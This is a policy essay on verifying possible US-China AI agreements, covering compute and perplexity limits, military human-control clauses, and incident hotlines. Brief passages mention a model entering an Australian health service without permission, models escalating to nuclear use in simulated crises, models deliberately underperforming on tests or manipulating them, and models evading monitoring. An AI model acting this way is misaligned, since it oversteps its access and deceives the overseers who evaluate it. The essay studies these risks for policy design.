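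A limit on computation can also fail to reduce danger when everyone obeys it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If the limit had been 10²⁶ operations, even perfect inspection would have found no breach in the training of those models. Baker and colleagues had already warned that confirming a developer obeyed a technical rule does not show that the rule reduced the danger.

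### What stays hidden

Drafters should avoid making a breach depend on intent, because monitoring equipment can't record it. The 2015 US-China hacking pledge had this problem, since it covered the theft of trade secrets only when the intent was to give companies a competitive advantage.

Inspectors would also miss small-scale research. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. A few researchers with a small cluster could find a better training method without any inspector noticing.

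The use of a model inside a military command system is harder still to observe. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme to link sensors and weapons across all the armed forces, in three stages called "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mainly in the second stage, to sort incoming information for commanders. The programme also aims to include nuclear command and control. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and those chips sit on a secret network that foreign inspectors cannot reach.

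### Human involvement in military decisions

The understanding that American officials described after the Shenzhen summit mentions "major" operations and a human "being involved" but defines neither term. The table shows how negotiators could write clauses that are easier to check. The strong texts in this table and the next two are invented.

| Weak text | Strong text | Past failure it answers |
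|---|---|---|
| "Major military operations" | "Any use of a weapon against a person, a crewed vehicle or a building" | The two sides could read "government" differently in the 2015 pledge |
| "A human will be involved" | "An officer will see the target and evidence for it that did not come from an AI system, and will be free to refuse" | The 2024 nuclear promise covers the decision but not the information behind it |
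| No mention of later targets | "If a weapon can choose targets after launch, the officer will first set the area, the time limit and the type of target" | The Washington Naval Treaty capped battleships, so navies built cruisers |
| "Except where necessary" | "Except for the systems in Annex A, such as ships' guns that fire at incoming missiles" | The 2013 definition of intrusion software also covered defensive tools |
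| "The sides will exchange views" | "Every March each side will hand over its rules on who may approve an attack, and answer questions about them in person" | Few governments read one another's biological declarations |
| "The sides will discuss concerns" | "A side that suspects a breach may present times, positions and video at a yearly meeting. The other will reply within 60 days" | The 2015 dialogue reviewed requests for help, not compliance with the pledge |

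The second row matters most. An officer who sees only the software's recommendation has no basis for doubting it. Requiring the officer to look directly at separate evidence, such as a drone image, provides a way to check the recommendation before approving it. This also slows the attack, so both militaries would probably resist the requirement.

The two sides could exchange their rules, training manuals and lists of exempt systems. They could also invite each other's officers to an exercise in which someone refuses the software's advice. But none of this would prove what happens in a real operation. A government could forge an approval record after the strike, and no military would open its command software to a rival that might learn how to attack it. The United States and Russia never settled their dispute over the American launchers in Romania, which was also about software.

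So outsiders could check the exchanges but not the conduct, which makes most of this clause a confidence-building measure. The clause might still affect conduct, because officers would have a written standard to cite when a superior told them to skip a step. Both governments also have selfish reasons to comply. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which five commercial language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in a few runs some of them chose nuclear weapons.

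Self-interest would give states less reason to keep the promise in wartime. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, no officer can see its target, and the commander must either give up the attack or let the drone decide alone. Negotiators who want the promise to hold in wartime would have to write down what happens when the link fails.

### Incident notification

This clause is the easiest of the three to check, because the country that should have been warned often has its own evidence. If Chinese engineers find an American model in a ministry's network and the United States hasn't warned China, they know the promise may have failed.

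The existing lines between Beijing and Washington are slow and politically fragile. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that the military telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the older hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the collision near Hainan in 2001. But in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared an American attack, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly used the military link to reassure them (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

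| Weak text | Strong text | Past failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious AI incidents" | "An AI system enters a computer on the other side's territory without its owner's permission, or someone steals a model on the agreed list" | Each government decides which disease outbreaks are abnormal enough to declare |
| "In a timely manner" | "Within 12 hours of the developer's discovery. Each government will require its developers to report to it within six" | Wassenaar members have up to 60 days to report some sales |
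| "Through appropriate channels" | "To the engineer and the diplomat on duty, whose names both sides will keep up to date, and who may answer without asking permission" | China refused the American defence secretary's call in 2023 |
| "Relevant information" | "The time, the model, the networks it reached, whether it is still running and how to block it, with a fuller report in 10 days" | Wassenaar's reports on less sensitive goods leave out the buyer's name |
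| No mention of fault | "A notice is confidential and admits no fault" | Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on bad meat |
| "The sides will maintain the channel" | "Each side will make one unannounced test call a month. Both will publish how many calls the other answered within 15 minutes" | The 2015 dialogue lapsed after three meetings |
| "In a spirit of mutual respect" | "Neither side will suspend the channel over another dispute" | China suspended military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 |

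Karson and Koh suggest a different trigger, defining an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This would spare officials many trivial notices, but someone would have to judge how dangerous the event is while it is still unfolding. The OpenAI model that entered an Australian health statistics service might not have qualified. A trigger based on unauthorised entry would produce more notices, some of them trivial, but engineers could apply it without consulting a minister. Frequent small notices would also keep the staff in practice.

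An event-based trigger would also let the U.S. and China tell each other that a program has escaped without first agreeing on what counts as a "genuine security threat", which could take years. China's state broadcaster used that phrase in a post before the September talks, asking for a distinction between such a threat and ordinary technological competition. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments define the phrase, starting narrowly. They will need some such definition before they can agree on limits.

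On other points the strong text follows Karson and Koh. They want civilian agencies to run the channel, because military channels suffer most in a political crisis, and they want routine exchanges between emergencies. The State Department would work with the American government's AI testing centre, and the Chinese foreign ministry with the country's internet regulator. Officials would share technical facts and leave blame to other forums. Karson and Koh would also keep the scheme voluntary, but a voluntary scheme can still set exact deadlines.

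Meeting the 12-hour deadline depends on the developer, and Karson and Koh describe incident reporting inside both countries as underdeveloped. They would start anyway and improve it later. That seems right for the test calls and the staffing, which don't need any company's help. But a government that signs the deadline before it has a domestic reporting rule is promising something it can't control.

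A government could also abuse the clause. If its spies used an AI agent to break into a rival's network and the rival noticed, the government could send a notice describing the operation as an accident. The notice would have to explain how to block the agent, which would help the rival, so the requirement would discourage this abuse but not prevent it.

Ruhl would go further and have each side announce its major training runs. He bases this on a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to report nuclear accidents and give warning of some missile launches. Unlike a missile launch, which everyone can see, a company's unannounced training run is hard for a rival to detect.

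### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting capability instead of computation. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may surpass people and to require proof of "sufficient safeguards" before each further step. They gave no numbers, and Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

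A language model processes text in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower values of either measure mean better prediction, so a limit on capability sets a minimum loss.

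Developers already measure pre-training loss, a computer can calculate it without anyone's opinion, and a limit on it would account for improvements in method, which a limit on computation would not. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider such a limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and would support a simple version as one part of a larger scheme.

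But comparing companies is difficult, as Pachocki acknowledges. The score depends on the test text, and OpenAI uses its own internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German site KIberblick. The score also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, with a total loss of 250. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

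A lower score doesn't always mean a more accurate model, either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. On a test with two possible answers to each question, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time is always right, but its loss is 0.67. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions in ten and 0.4 on the tenth is wrong a tenth of the time, but its loss is only 0.10. This probably matters less for comparing frontier models on large amounts of text than for small tests, but drafters should know that the score depends on confidence as well as accuracy.

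### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most serious problem with a loss limit is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's combined measure of ability gives them 127 and 142.5, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

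Mowshowitz observes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's own graph also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until GPT-5.3. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Negotiators would therefore be setting a limit without knowing what a model at that limit could do.

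Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Companies usually cheat on tests to look better, but here they would want to look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If it gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, a single "zebra" in the test text makes its loss infinite, so it satisfies any limit. An inspector would spot that trick, but leaving most computer code out of pretraining and teaching it later would be harder to recognise as cheating.

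The third objection is that an agreement restricting only pretraining will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. By contrast, when the naval powers switched from battleships to cruisers, the cruisers were at least no more dangerous than the battleships they replaced.

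Kaplan would therefore also track a model's abilities once all its training is done, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That speedup is currently a poor basis for a limit, because METR could not measure it precisely even with access to Anthropic's internal data.

### A limit that someone could enforce

The next clause is for companies in one country. A version for two governments would require better ways of inspecting data centres than exist now.

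| Weak text | Strong text | Past failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| "How capable models become relative to people" | "Loss per character on a sealed test text, and the score on agreed tests after all training. A model reaches the limit when it reaches either" | Capping one class of warship moved the competition to another |
| "Evolving limits" | "The numbers in Annex A, which also apply to models that only employees use" | Companies that signed in Seoul each set their own limits |
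| "Until sufficient safeguards are in place" | "Until the company's monitors have caught at least 95 of 100 harmful actions that the evaluator hid in its systems" | Anthropic judged for itself whether its risks were under control |
| "Independent experts will advise" | "A public body will choose and pay an evaluator, who will see the training records, run both tests and publish a yes or no within 30 days" | Auditors under the White House Accord report to the company's own board |
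| "The parties may revisit the limits" | "The parties will review the numbers every three months. If they cannot agree, the evaluator will set them" | Russia can block any change to the Wassenaar lists |
| "Any breach would be a serious concern" | "The company will stop using the model within 24 hours, and the government will buy nothing from it until the evaluator confirms this" | The 2015 pledge contained no penalty, and Washington made little use of the sanctions outside it |

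Using two measures makes simple tricks less useful. A company that worsens its loss score on purpose still has to get past the tests, where a strong model will score well unless it deliberately performs badly. Some models might do that, so the evaluator also needs the training records. The hidden test of the company's monitors gives "sufficient safeguards" a concrete meaning, though the threshold of 95 out of 100 is arbitrary, and a model could behave in ways the evaluator did not think to imitate.

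Retaliation in kind suited the two Cold War navies, but the penalty here avoids it because it would not suit AI developers. If one company trains a model that is too dangerous, letting its competitors do the same would increase the danger. The penalty has to take away something else the company wants, and only a government or a large customer can do that. A government may have to approve the arrangement anyway, because the president might be able to use antitrust law against companies that coordinate a slowdown, as Leicht and Singer note.

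Companies can make simpler promises in the meantime. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Once somebody had defined "new frontier model", an evaluator inside the company could check both delays against the computer logs, because dates are much easier to verify than capabilities. But two weeks may be too short to find a serious problem, so a promise that is easy to check may not achieve much.

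### Whether to sign anything

The R Street Institute recommends that Washington talk to Beijing without signing any agreement. Its main example is Japan's decision in 1934 to leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which left the other members with fleets designed around the treaty's limits. The treaty required two years' notice, so the limits formally lasted until the end of 1936, but a battleship took longer than two years to build.

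An AI company that accepts a limit keeps its chips and staff and could probably resume training within weeks, a much shorter delay than the one that hurt the other navies. But a lead in AI may grow by itself, which a lead in battleships did not. If AI tools double the speed of research, a government that cheats for six months gains a year's progress at the old rate, and may use it to move faster still. Any limit between the two countries should therefore be short and renewable, and should end for both on the day either announces it is leaving.

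That would deal with an open withdrawal like Japan's but not with hidden cheating like the Soviet biological programme. R Street argues that nobody could tell an honest AI research programme from a dishonest one. This is true of small-scale research. Large training runs are different, because inspectors can count chips and may eventually be able to establish what the chips were used for most of the time. But McCandlish's figures support R Street on the more important point, because the amount of computing that inspectors can measure is a poor guide to what a model can do.

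R Street does not oppose crisis channels or voluntary norms, and it praises the Cold War hotline. It could probably accept most of the notification clause, which doesn't restrict anyone's research. But it might object to the Treasury leading the negotiations for the American side, since it says the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety".

MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026) also recommends putting off commitments. It proposes regular meetings where technical experts would compare their methods for testing AI models and keeping them under control, without either side trading anything. It uses the 2024 nuclear statement as an example, because each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons and would have done so whatever the other decided. The governments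 negotiated only when and how to announce it.

Parallel restraint of this kind is safe for both sides because it requires only what they would do anyway. It therefore has little effect, and it cannot produce the restraint that matters most, where one side would hold back only if the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander make a stronger case about timing. Experts who have compared tests can write definitions that work, whereas the Wassenaar members agreed on a definition of intrusion software before hearing from the researchers. But MacCarthy and Schonander were too cautious about the pace. In July they doubted that the next phase could produce a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, and in September the two governments announced an incident channel, though without the red lines.

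Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a real pact is possible because it doesn't need trust. The pact would focus on catastrophes that neither government wants and leave out values, privacy and military use. The two sides would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models trying to manipulate their tests. When those signs appeared, both would slow or stop particular kinds of work. Wagman accepts that verification can't be perfect and aims to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice.

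This is the same reasoning as in the compliance formula, and it has the same weakness. A government that believed superintelligence was within reach might expect to gain more by cheating than it could lose from any punishment. The warning signs also need numerical thresholds. If one side reads "rapid growth" as 20 per cent a year and the other as 200 per cent, they will disagree just when they are supposed to slow down. Wagman's approach better suits dangers that threaten the developer first, such as losing control of a model, because a government gains little by cheating on those.

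Neither government is ready for such a pact. The Center for American Progress reports that Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow down as "fearmongering". The Chinese broadcaster's post also said that the United States must first prove that any rules bind its own companies, and mentioned outside audits. The Center thinks American law is already moving toward such audits, since Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That gives Washington a reason to write a checkable limit for its own companies first, because it would learn whether the measure works and have an answer for Beijing.

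The governments could sign the notification clause now, since it requires little of them and a failure to warn may be discovered. They could start exchanging military rules while their officers argue about definitions. A capability limit between the two countries should wait until at least one of them has tried such a limit domestically.

### When vague wording helps

Drafters sometimes have good reasons to be vague. The American and Soviet navies could not agree on a distance, so they agreed to keep "well clear" of each other. The general ban in the Biological Weapons Convention has not gone out of date, as a list of germs would have. By contrast, the Wassenaar members' definition of intrusion software was exact but wrong, and they took four years to correct it.

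AI changes so quickly that a clause that specified a loss figure in 2026 could be useless by 2028, and a list of dangerous abilities would probably omit the next one. But vague wording also causes political problems. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes them in the debate over "pacing" AI. As long as the word has no clear meaning, opponents can attack proposals that nobody has made, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual policy would bring.

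The naval agreement worked despite a loose phrase because it had a regular procedure for complaints. Similarly, an AI agreement can state the duty in general words in its main text and put the numbers in an annex, where the parties replace them on fixed dates. Negotiators who cannot agree on a number can leave it blank if they write down who will fill it in and by when.
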